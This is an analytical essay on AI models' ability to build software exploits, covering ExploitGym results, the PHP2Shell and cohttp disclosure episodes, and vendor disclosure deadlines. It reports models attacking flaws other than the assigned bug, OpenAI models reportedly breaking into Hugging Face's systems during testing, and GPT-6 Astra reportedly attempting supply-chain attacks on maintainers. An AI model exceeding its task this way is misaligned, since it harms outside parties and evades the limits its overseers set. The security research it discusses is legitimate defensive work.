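Anyone who tests a current model will probably face the same decisions. GLM-5.3's run left 149 inputs that crash both versions. In the 2026 study, 35 of 759 such inputs still crashed the newest version of the software. If the same share of GLM-5.3's inputs did, that would be about seven. Stronger models may also exploit the vulnerabilities they find. During the test on recent vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI says it is disclosing both to the maintainers.

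## ExploitGym: what models do when given the triggering input

ExploitGym gives a model the kind of triggering input that CyberGym requires it to make, and the model has to turn that input into an attack. This makes ExploitGym the most direct published test of how much such an input helps an attacker who uses AI. Two groups had the idea separately. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Nico Schiller of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had already begun a prototype when one of CyberGym's authors gave a talk there, and the groups joined forces. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also authors, but Wang and colleagues say that the academics designed the benchmark and the companies gave feedback, access to models and help with some of the runs.

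### The task

Wang and colleagues collected 898 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed.

| Software | Vulnerabilities | Sources of the triggering inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software | 520 | Mostly CyberGym; Claude Opus 4.6 made the rest |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers | 185 | Tests published with the fixes, and attachments to bug reports |
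| The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system | 193 | Automatic crash reports, and known exploits cut down until they only showed the bug |

For each vulnerability, the model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and the triggering input. Wang and colleagues withhold the fix to make the task realistic, though anyone attacking an old open-source bug could normally read the fix.

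The program under attack runs on a separate system that contains a secret value. The model can read this value only by running code with privileges it should not have. The model has two hours, during which it can reset the target and try again any number of times. It can download standard software packages but has no other internet access, so it can't look up a published exploit. If the model obtains the secret, a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt, which counts as a success only if the agent judges that the attack used the supplied bug.

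### Results with the defences off

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Share of 898 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 6.0% |

No other model had more than 15 successes, and Claude Opus 4.7 had fewer than the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off their usual cyber filters for the study, and GPT-5.5 had no successes in runs with the filters on.

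GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per vulnerability, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. That is about $260 per working exploit, counting failed attempts.

The top two models' results are not strictly comparable, partly because Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials itself. Anthropic's own account, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), says that every model had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues mention that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions.

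The percentages probably understate what the models can do. Some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many, because most have no known exploit. Each model also had only one attempt at each bug, and some of GPT-5.4's failures were refusals. More time also helps the strongest models. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Berkeley group behind the benchmark, reports that Mythos Preview went from 127 successes after two hours to 204 after six, and was still gaining. The 127 differs from the 157 in the main results, probably because it comes from a separate run. If so, chance and small changes in the set-up can move a score by 30. At least one attempt succeeded on 239 of the bugs, or 27%, across all models and runs.

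Some triggering inputs are much more useful to an attacker than others. In V8, the models did better on bugs that people reported than on bugs that a fuzzer found, which are often shallow or hard to exploit. A corpus like ARVO contains only bugs that fuzzers found, so a typical input from it may be less useful than one that a researcher attached to a bug report.

### Results with the defences on

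All of these results come from programs with some standard defences disabled. One defence loads a program at unpredictable memory addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where anything is. Another puts a marker value in memory and checks whether it has been overwritten. V8 has a sandbox that confines the damage from a memory error, and Linux can restrict which parts of the kernel an unprivileged program can reach.

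Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and had each model repeat the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 25 of 107 | 17 of 38 | 3 of 12 | 45 of 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 of 71 | 3 of 27 | 8 of 22 | 21 of 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 38 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 54 |

The other models had no successes left. Mythos Preview's result falls from 17.5% to 5.0% of the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.5's from 13.4% to 2.3%. For someone with a modern, well-configured computer, these lower figures better indicate what an attacker could do with a triggering input in two hours. The higher figures better indicate the models' skill and the danger to old or badly configured machines, which might well include the photo kiosk in the Picta example.

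The defences account for only part of the drop. A model that solves a hard task once may fail on a second attempt under the same conditions. Wang and colleagues don't report a repeat run with the defences still off, which would have shown how often this happens. They also didn't rerun the tasks that a model had failed, some of which it might have solved on a second attempt despite the defences. Mythos Preview could therefore probably exploit somewhat more than 45 of the bugs with the defences on.

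Even an attack that gets past these defences is not yet an attack on a real product. The V8 target is only the engine, without the rest of the browser, and the ordinary programs are mostly OSS-Fuzz's small test programs rather than finished applications. Real attackers may also have only one chance, as Cheng and colleagues point out, whereas the models could reset the target and try again.

### Attacks through other flaws

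Mythos Preview obtained the secret on 226 of the tasks, but only 157 of those attacks used the bug it had been given. GPT-5.5 obtained it on 210, and 120 of those attacks used the given bug. So 69 of Mythos Preview's attacks (31%) and 90 of GPT-5.5's (43%) used a different flaw.

For an attacker, who wants to get in and doesn't care how, the relevant totals are 226 and 210, which put the two models almost level. A maintainer who wants to know how serious a particular bug is needs an attack that uses that bug, because an attack through a different one could make a harmless crash look dangerous.

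These results seem to weaken the case for withholding triggering inputs. If a model can find a different exploitable bug in an old version of a program, keeping one crash file secret protects that version's users from only one of several possible attacks. Wang and colleagues read some of the records and found cases in which the agent decided that the supplied bug could not be exploited and looked for a new one, sometimes by reading the source code and occasionally by running a fuzzer. In those cases, the supplied input took up the agent's time without helping the attack.

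More often, the agent was studying the supplied bug when it noticed a more powerful flaw nearby, for instance in code that checked its data less carefully. In these cases the input may have been very useful, because it showed the model which part of a large program to read. Bugs tend to occur near each other. A programmer who forgot to check the width in Picta may also have forgotten to check the height, in which case a crash file for the width bug would help an attacker find the height bug, even after the width bug was fixed. Wang and colleagues don't say how many of the 159 attacks were of each kind, so we can't tell how many depended on the input.

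Because the programs are old versions, the models may have known about other flaws in them from training data and used those in some of the attacks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a similar case in ExploitBench, where Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and recalled a different known one. Such attacks are weak evidence of how well a model would do against current software without a triggering input.

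The division between intended and unintended attacks is fairly reliable. Two of the researchers labelled 58 of the attacks by hand. As judges, GPT-5.5 matched their labels on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Opus 4.6 wrongly attributed two of the 28 unintended attacks in the sample to the supplied bug, when they had used another one. It was also the only judge of the runs that Anthropic carried out. At the same error rate, about five of the 157 Mythos Preview successes classed as intended would belong with the 69 classed as unintended.

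According to Decipher, OpenAI models taking the test without their usual safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July 2026. This was the most drastic of the unintended routes.

### How much the input adds

To measure how much the input helps, researchers could run the benchmark twice with the same descriptions, once with the inputs and once without. ExploitGym allows this because they can withhold the input, the description and the fix independently. Wang and colleagues say this lets them measure how performance changes with less guidance, but they published results only for runs with the input. Neither Anthropic's account of the benchmark nor OpenAI's reports of later scores include the comparison. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a second run of GPT-5.5 would cost roughly $31,000.

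The existing results do set an upper limit on how much the input helped. It can't add more successes than a model achieves with it, so it raised Mythos Preview's success rate by at most 17.5 percentage points, or 25.2 if attacks through other flaws count. For GLM-5.1, a Chinese model that exploited only four of the bugs, the limit is less than half a point. Triggering inputs are of almost no use to an attacker whose model can't turn them into working exploits.

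For the stronger models, CyberGym's results allow a rough estimate. Most of the 520 ordinary-program bugs come from CyberGym, where models have to make the input from a description. Suppose that a model can rebuild the inputs for the bugs it can exploit as often as it does for CyberGym's bugs in general, and that this leaves it enough time to build the exploit. Then

uplift ≈ share exploited with the input × (1 − CyberGym score).

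The news site The Decoder reports the CyberGym scores of the two GPT models, and the Mythos score is the one from April 2026.

| Model | Ordinary programs exploited with the input | CyberGym score | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.6% | 83.1% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.7% | 81.8% | 2.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.3% | 79.0% | 1.5 points |

These estimates are much smaller than the 14.7 points that the input added to GLM-5.3's chance of causing a crash in CyberGym, because most crashes never become exploits. They could be too low, since rebuilding the input might take up much of the two hours, or too high, if the bugs that are easy to exploit are also easy to trigger. They don't cover V8 or the kernel, where rebuilding an input may be harder. I would not rely on the exact figures, but an uplift of a few points seems more likely than one near the upper limit.

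The two GPT models show why the uplift may be small. GPT-5.5 built more than twice as many exploits as GPT-5.4, although their CyberGym scores are less than three points apart. Both could already make most triggering inputs themselves, but they differed in how well they could turn those inputs into exploits. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly says that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored too close to the maximum on many older benchmarks to be told apart, and that the gap became clear only on harder tests such as ExploitGym.

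An attacker without the input may still have the fix. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 in 21 of 41 cases on ExploitBench, which gives the model a vulnerable version of the engine and the fix for one bug. In ExploitGym, with the input but without the fix, it exploited 17 of 185 V8 bugs when the defences were on. These results don't show that a fix helps an attacker more than an input does, because the ExploitBench bugs come from a list of V8 exploits and the model had six attempts at each.

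The tests that ship with a fix can also reveal the input. Google keeps the files its fuzzers find in V8 private, but Wang and colleagues recovered triggering inputs from these tests.

Building an exploit from a security fix already costs little. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so its developer can't cut off an attacker's access to it.

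### Newer models

Later scores are higher, but they come from runs under different conditions.

| Model | Time limit | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 hours | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 hours | 15.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 25.95% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | not given | 39.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 hours | 24.9% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 hours | 33.7% | OpenAI |
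| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 42.4% | Penligent |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for that model, offers the fairest comparison because it scores two models under the same two-hour limit. GPT-5.5, released in April, had a success rate of 15.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had a success rate of 24.9%. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a version for verified defenders that refuses fewer requests. The security vendor Penligent took the figure for Astra, which corresponds to about 381 of the 898 bugs, from OpenAI's launch material.

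GPT-5.5's score nearly doubles from one report to another, so a difference between two models' scores means little unless the conditions match. More time or counting attacks that used other flaws could explain the higher score. Newer models' training data may also cover more of the bugs. According to Socket, OpenAI acknowledges this problem for Astra's ExploitBench score.

### What the researchers released

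Wang and colleagues defend the benchmark in an ethics statement, saying that the dataset poses no immediate risk because all the data came from public sources and developers had fixed every vulnerability before it was added. They say they would report any unknown vulnerability the tests revealed and withhold the details until a patch was available or 90 days had passed. They don't say whether the tests revealed any.

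The ExploitGym benchmark is open to everyone. Its code is on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to kenhuangus, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, and there is a public leaderboard. The ethics statement says that ExploitGym is strictly for research and evaluation, but the licence allows any use of the code. The strongest models in the study were much less widely available than the benchmark.

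The statement is mostly convincing about the inputs. Most were already public, and for some of the kernel bugs the researchers replaced a complete public exploit with a less dangerous input that only triggers the bug. But the public sources had no triggering inputs for the bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 worked on, so those inputs were new. They could help someone attack users who haven't updated, although a person with a similar model could make them too.

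The claim that every bug had been fixed is less certain. ExploitGym takes most of its bugs in ordinary programs from CyberGym, where Ding and Wu judged about one fix in seven to be incomplete. Later versions of the software may have completed some of those fixes. The researchers could have checked this by running each input against the newest version.

The testing environment may be more useful to an attacker than the inputs. It contains hundreds of vulnerable programs, ready to run, and an automatic check that uses a secret value to determine whether an attack has worked. Developers could use that check as a reward to train a model to write exploits, much as *Mastermind* uses CyberGym's scoring stages. Defenders could train a model the same way to find out which of their bugs are dangerous.

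## PHP and cohttp in 2026: attacks rebuilt from hints

In a benchmark like CyberGym, researchers decide what information the model is given. In August and October 2026, two open-source projects each kept the triggering input for a serious flaw private, but other information about the flaws became public before users could install a fix.

### A rumour about cohttp

In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps to maintain the OCaml compiler, published "the rumour is the exploit", about a vulnerability in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to handle web traffic. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the main finding. Madhavapeddy's AI agents could find the exploit from knowing "roughly what it was about", so an attacker who had heard the rumour could have used the exploit well before the public patch.

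The proposed fix was visible before users could install a release containing it. A reader commenting under Schneier's post said that probes arrived within ten minutes.

Madhavapeddy's experiment is good evidence that AI can rebuild an attack from a hint. The flaw was new, so the agents can hardly have remembered it from their training data. But the experiment involved only one expert and one bug. Madhavapeddy knows OCaml far better than most attackers, and may have steered the agents well without meaning to. The passage Schneier quotes also doesn't mention a comparison run without the hint, so the agents might have found the flaw anyway.

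The probes provide much less evidence about AI. Ten minutes is quick enough to suggest that a program was watching the public source code, but such a program doesn't need a language model. Servers also receive random scans all the time, and a probe is not a successful attack.

Simon Willison, a software developer, concluded from the case that existing embargo practices in open source no longer work and that projects need new ones. Another of Schneier's readers lists Madhavapeddy's suggestions: develop fixes in private, release continuously, and have network providers block attacks on sites that haven't updated. Madhavapeddy also complained that small projects have no access to the strongest models, and was working with Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If those agents found the exploit, many attackers could have used them too.

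### Ten weeks of secret work on PHP

PHP is a much larger target, used by about 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. The two flaws known as PHP2Shell were memory-safety bugs that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024 while fixing something else that an outside audit had found. The team suspected that an attack might be possible but found no way to carry one out. Every fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing software or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and attributes it to the team's decision-making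 process and lack of resources.

An audit with AI tools, which the security company Calif began on 30 July 2026, ended the delay. The audit was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme in which security engineers look for flaws in open-source software and check the findings before maintainers see them. Calif reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, sent its own report on 24 August.

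In *PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first*, Constantin (2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can help defenders find such flaws before criminals do. Calif was more cautious. It had used only generally available models and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

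Calif's account is less reassuring than OpenAI's. If three teams could find the same problem within two weeks, partly with a commercially available model, an attacker who looked in the same place could have found it too. The teams were all auditing PHP, though, so we can't infer from their success how likely an attacker was to look there.

The reports also show how much a working demonstration can help maintainers. In 2024 the maintainers had a theory about the problem but no attack, and they left it unfixed. Once they had the attack, fixing the problem became the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. They got this benefit from a private report, without publication.

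The repair was still slow. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that developers proposed the fix on 25 September and finished it on 18 October, and that it changed 390 files. The team had also published 15 vulnerabilities since 1 July and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the release, describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time, and asks for money from companies that depend on PHP.

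### The leak

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the problem |
| 24 August | Wiz reports it |
| 25 September | Developers propose a fix |
| 17 October | Someone tries to attack a decoy server |
| 18 October | Developers finish the fix |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identifiers start to circulate online |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
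| 22 October, 15:00 | The release time planned before the leak |
| 24 October | A researcher's decoys record successful attacks |
| 25 October | Researchers find traces of attacks on real systems |

The secret held for 70 days, until a user of the forum Hacker News posted the identifiers of both flaws and claimed that they were of the highest severity and affected versions as old as PHP 5. The user had not known about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The post came down, but screenshots had already spread.

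The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and wrote that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday at 11am ET". Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and the Foundation said that copies of the video "accelerated development" of exploits (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Early on 21 October, Chainguard, which distributes secured versions of open-source software, released packages that already contained the fix. It had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update on time. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions.

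PHP moved the release forward by about a day, but could not publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged. For 23 hours, anyone could learn of the flaws, but almost nobody could install a patch. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) gives 21 October as the original release date, but both the Foundation and watchTowr's message point to the 22nd.

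The EU's cybersecurity response team and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare to patch immediately and advised taking systems offline. Companies and governments took down hundreds of websites on 21 October. Some of that disruption would have happened even without a leak, because a flaw this serious calls for urgent updates on any date. But if a patch had already been available, most sites could have updated in minutes instead of waiting offline.

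The leak also misinformed defenders. Daubois says the rumours were right about the severity of the flaws but wrong about most of the details. The most repeated workaround applied to only one of the two flaws, and none of the write-ups Daubois had read mentioned the first workaround in PHP's own advisory. Someone who relied on the rumours could have thought a vulnerable server was safe.

The embargo made it hard for maintainers to correct such mistakes. When someone asked whether the popular workaround was enough, the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard answered that only updating would help, and added, "I sadly know too much." *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) includes this exchange in its running collection of reports on the episode.

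### Did anyone rebuild the attack before the patch?

The reports by Greig, Constantin and Poireault don't confirm that anyone used AI to rebuild the PHP attack from the leaked hints and posted it before the release. That would have been a striking example of reconstruction. According to Greig, several supposed exploits circulated on the evening of 20 October, and the Foundation found none that worked.

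People were certainly trying to attack. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a request that looked like an attack and reached the company's decoy servers at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the leak and 16 hours before the patch. These decoys only record what arrives, so they can't show whether an attack would have worked. Amazon's decoys received several different attempts from about 02:00 UTC the next morning. Amazon thought more than one group was responsible, and could not tell whether any attempt would have succeeded against a real system.

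watchTowr also said that it had reproduced the bug, according to a report that Daubois cites. But watchTowr knew when the embargo was due to end, so it may have had more to work with than the rumours.

None of this proves that AI was involved. Seven hours is fast, and language models could well explain that, but an expert could also send a crude attempt in that time. The attempts also came after the video, so some of the senders had more than a rumour to work from.

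The attempt of 17 October is harder to explain, because it came three days before the leak. Amazon traced it to a commercial service that hides its users' addresses and said it was unclear how the attacker had learned of the flaw. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the same date for the first attempts. Someone who knew the secret may have passed it on. Or the attacker may have found the flaw independently, as three teams of defenders had done that August, in which case the embargo was already failing before any leak.

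### Attacks after the patch

On 21 October, PHP published the fix together with technical details of the flaws. Attackers then had roughly what CyberGym gives a model at the level that provides the most information, except for a crash trace. The release did not include Calif's working attack.

The missing piece seems to have slowed attackers only briefly. On 24 October, decoy servers run by Adel Karimi, who leads threat detection at the AI company Perplexity, recorded the first confirmed successful attacks. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* puts the number at 35 and notes that Karimi had set up the servers to make an attack easy. As of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no successful attack on a real organisation. Unit 42 had linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but withdrew the claim when it could not confirm how the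 attackers had got in.

But by 25 October, researchers at the security company Dream had found traces of what looked like an AI-assisted Chinese campaign. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second flaw and taken full control of 25 servers. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 compromised firewalls in four countries. Attackers therefore reached victims within four days of the patch. By Dream's account AI helped them, but how much is unclear because by then they could also read the fix.

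Most attempts appear to have failed. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports more than 209,000 attempts against the company's sensors by 28 October and two successes, both from one address. About one in 100,000 attempts therefore succeeded, although many of the sensors may not have been vulnerable. A watchTowr manager said that the whole industry had spent a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell", and that reliable, indiscriminate attacks had still not appeared.

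Reliable exploits existed in private. The security company Trail of Bits had one that its chief executive called "production-grade", and partners had shown Wiz others that worked against a variety of targets. In late October, Wiz still knew of no public code that could attack an arbitrary PHP server. Withholding the finished attack therefore had some value even after the flaw, the fix and an explanation were public. In ExploitGym too, building the exploit was much harder than triggering the bug.

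In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known victims is weak evidence that it did, because the alarm made people patch quickly or go offline. Many servers also remain exposed. An analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000, or about 15%, used versions too old to receive the patches. Cisco's security researchers estimated that half of the vulnerable systems might never be patched.

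PHP had to fix seven more critical flaws on 19 November, after the October release, one of them left by an incomplete earlier fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Another flaw had become public two days after the October patches, and PHP needed nearly four weeks to prepare an update for it (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). This delay suggests how exposed users would have been if the original flaws had leaked in August.

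### OpenAI's five-stage plan

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a general procedure for critical flaws in widely used software, drawn from its work on PHP. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

| Stage | Who is involved | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintainers, the finders and technical partners | Confirm the flaw, then build and test a fix |
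| 2 | Selected distributors, hosting companies and security vendors | Adapt the fix to older versions, test workarounds, write filters |
| 3 | Governments | Help to coordinate the response |
| 4 | More distributors, service providers and operators | Prepare for the release |
| 5 | Everyone | Install the patch, with published guidance |

Testing in the first stage includes having strong AI models look for ways around the fix and for related flaws. PHP still had to repair an incomplete fix in November, so this step doesn't catch everything.

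Who hears early depends on how much an organisation can do to protect others, how long it needs, and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers have the final say. Each participant gets only what its job requires. One company might receive signs of an attack to look for in its logs, while another gets a working proof of concept. The plan calls for a new selection for each flaw, whereas in Microsoft's programme the length of the warning depends on a fixed membership tier.

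The participants reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaks, if attackers start to use it, if a public patch reveals it, or if work on the fix stalls. The last condition would have applied to PHP in 2024 if anyone outside had known about the problem.

Zorz gives no date for publishing the full technical details or the triggering input. The fifth stage provides for guidance after the patch, which could mean a full explanation or only instructions for updating. For PHP, the technical explanation came out with the patch. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and operators how long the secret period should last and how to balance early notice against the risk of a leak. It also acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", the difficulty seen with cohttp.

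### What the secrecy bought

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the cooperation between researchers and AI companies a model in some ways but says it broke down "at the moment of truth". The Foundation similarly thinks the disclosure worked well until two days before the planned release.

The benefit of the 70 days of secrecy outweighed the harm done on the last day. If the flaws had leaked on 1 September, PHP's developers would have been nearly seven weeks from a finished fix, and attackers would have been working on the problem throughout. When the leak came, the fix was complete and needed only packaging, and there is no confirmed break-in from the 23 hours that followed. This judgement would change if the attacker of 17 October proved to have had a working exploit and used it on more than a decoy.

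Secrecy probably failed at the end because that was when most people knew. Take an invented case in which five organisations keep a secret for 60 days and 100 more then keep it for three. Each group adds 300 organisation-days of risk, so the last three days are as dangerous as the first 60. At the higher leak rate estimated earlier for Microsoft's members, 0.24% a year, the chance of a leak would be only

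600 ÷ 365 × 0.24% ≈ 0.4%.

PHP may have been unlucky, but a rate based on Microsoft's monthly patches is probably far too low for a flaw of this kind. People are much more tempted to share news of a flaw that affects most of the web than routine details. The forum user who posted the news had also apparently never agreed to keep it secret, unlike Microsoft's members.

Maintainers could reduce this risk by finishing the official packages before they tell the larger group. They could then release within an hour of a leak instead of 23 hours. But distributors and hosting companies with their own versions of PHP would have less time to prepare, and millions of sites depend on them for updates.

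PHP's developers could keep their secret for so long partly because a foundation paid several people to work on the fix full time, and eventually on weekends and around the clock. Few small projects have that kind of funding. The maintainers of a library such as cohttp can avoid the most obvious hint with fewer resources by keeping the fix private until the new release is ready, then publishing both together. Rumours can still spread, though, and the maintainers lose the public review that might have caught a bad fix.

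## Anthropic's move from 90 days to 30

PHP's developers needed 68 days from the first report to finish their fix. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would soon give maintainers 30 days to fix a serious vulnerability before making it public. The company searches open-source software with its Claude models, which find vulnerabilities much faster than maintainers fix them. Anthropic therefore holds a growing private collection of unfixed vulnerabilities.

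### The new deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) covers vulnerabilities reported on or after 1 January 2027. The disclosure deadline falls from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, and to 45 for all others. It stays at seven days when attackers are already exploiting the bug. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer doesn't answer the first report, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

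Suppose Claude finds a serious bug in Picta, the invented picture library, and the maintainer releases a patch 20 days after the report. Full details come out on day 65 under the old rules and day 50 under the new ones. If the maintainer never patches the bug, it becomes public on day 90 under the old rules and day 30 under the new ones.

Google's Project Zero had changed its rules three days earlier. Its *90+30 policy* had given vendors 90 days to release a patch and users another 30 to install it. The team now publishes on a fixed day, currently day 90. Silvanovich says this will move to day 60 in February 2027 and day 30 in January 2028. The table shows when full details of a serious bug become public if nobody grants an extension.

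| Policy | Patched on day 20 | Patched on day 85 | Never patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | Day 65 | Day 130 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Day 50 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 115 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
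| Project Zero, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

For now, Google Project Zero's new rule keeps a quickly patched bug secret for longer than the old one did, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. Slow vendors get less time, because the team has also abolished its 14-day grace period. The team counted 1,927 vulnerabilities between February 2015 and July 2025, of which vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Without the grace period, the 298 not fixed within 90 days (15%) would have become public unpatched, though some vendors would presumably have worked faster.

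Anthropic allows more exceptions. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* offers a 14-day extension to maintainers who are making progress, and more time for exceptionally complex fixes. PHP's very large fix would probably have qualified. Anthropic will also negotiate a disclosure date for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard.

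The two policies also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a bug can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it, so Project Zero ignores it when setting deadlines. Anthropic's deadline depends on severity, and people often rate the same bug differently. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when that happens, so a maintainer who rates a high-severity bug "medium" gains 15 days.

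They also disagree about the wait after a patch. Silvanovich says language models can work out a bug from its patch almost immediately, so waiting creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still wants to give users time to install the patch. The PHP case gives each side some support. Attackers reached victims within four days of the patch, but no public exploit that worked against any PHP server had appeared by late October. A 30-day wait probably gives users little protection from the best attackers and somewhat more from the rest.

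### Has rediscovery become more likely?

Anthropic mainly argues that its old policy assumed people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. The company now reports "a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery" as models improve, but doesn't give the rate.

Two 2017 estimates of how often vulnerabilities are independently rediscovered already differed widely. Ablon and Bogart's study for the RAND Corporation put the rate at 5.7% a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, many of them in browsers and Android, and put it at 15% to 20%. In their Android data, it reached 20% within 90 days.

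Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection of exploits with public disclosures, while Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for bugs that more than one person had reported. Popular products attract many bug hunters, which would push up the second estimate. Neither method counts attackers who find a bug and tell nobody. Google Project Zero says it can't know when an attacker had already found one of its bugs, but that this happens regularly enough to affect its policy.

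Rediscovery seems to be more common now. The same PHP problem drew three separate reports, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 found some of the same zero-days in the CyberGym study. VulnCheck, a security company, found several bugs in Anthropic's records that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. One was in the encryption library OpenSSL, where the security company AISLE had found the bug and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that curl, the widely used data-transfer program Stenberg leads, now receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools.

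In all of these cases, defenders found the same bugs, which shows that attackers could find them too, but not how often they do. Anthropic notes when someone else had already reported a bug it found, so it could provide a better figure by publishing the share of its findings that were duplicates each month.

Even a high rate of rediscovery doesn't automatically justify a shorter deadline. Consider the serious bugs that maintainers would patch between day 30 and day 90 under the old rule. During those 60 days, attackers learn of a bug only if one of them finds it, with probability *q*. Under the new rule, the pressure leads maintainers to patch a share *s* of these bugs by day 30, and everyone learns of the rest. If users can't protect themselves without a patch, the new rule exposes fewer bugs only when

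1 − *s* < *q*, or *s* > 1 − *q*.

At Ablon and Bogart's rate, *q* is about 1%, so the new rule would have to speed up 99% of the late patches. The required share falls to 80% if attackers rediscover 20% of the bugs within those 60 days, and to 50% if they rediscover half.

The calculation somewhat understates the benefits of the new rule, because a public warning lets some users switch off the vulnerable feature and may also lead maintainers to release a patch sooner. Still, the calculation shows that the argument depends at least as much on how maintainers respond as on rediscovery. Deadlines have worked on large companies. Google Project Zero says one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But most of Anthropic's reports go to open-source projects, many of which have far fewer people.

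### Reported, fixed and overdue

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its findings. On 2 November 2026 it showed:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
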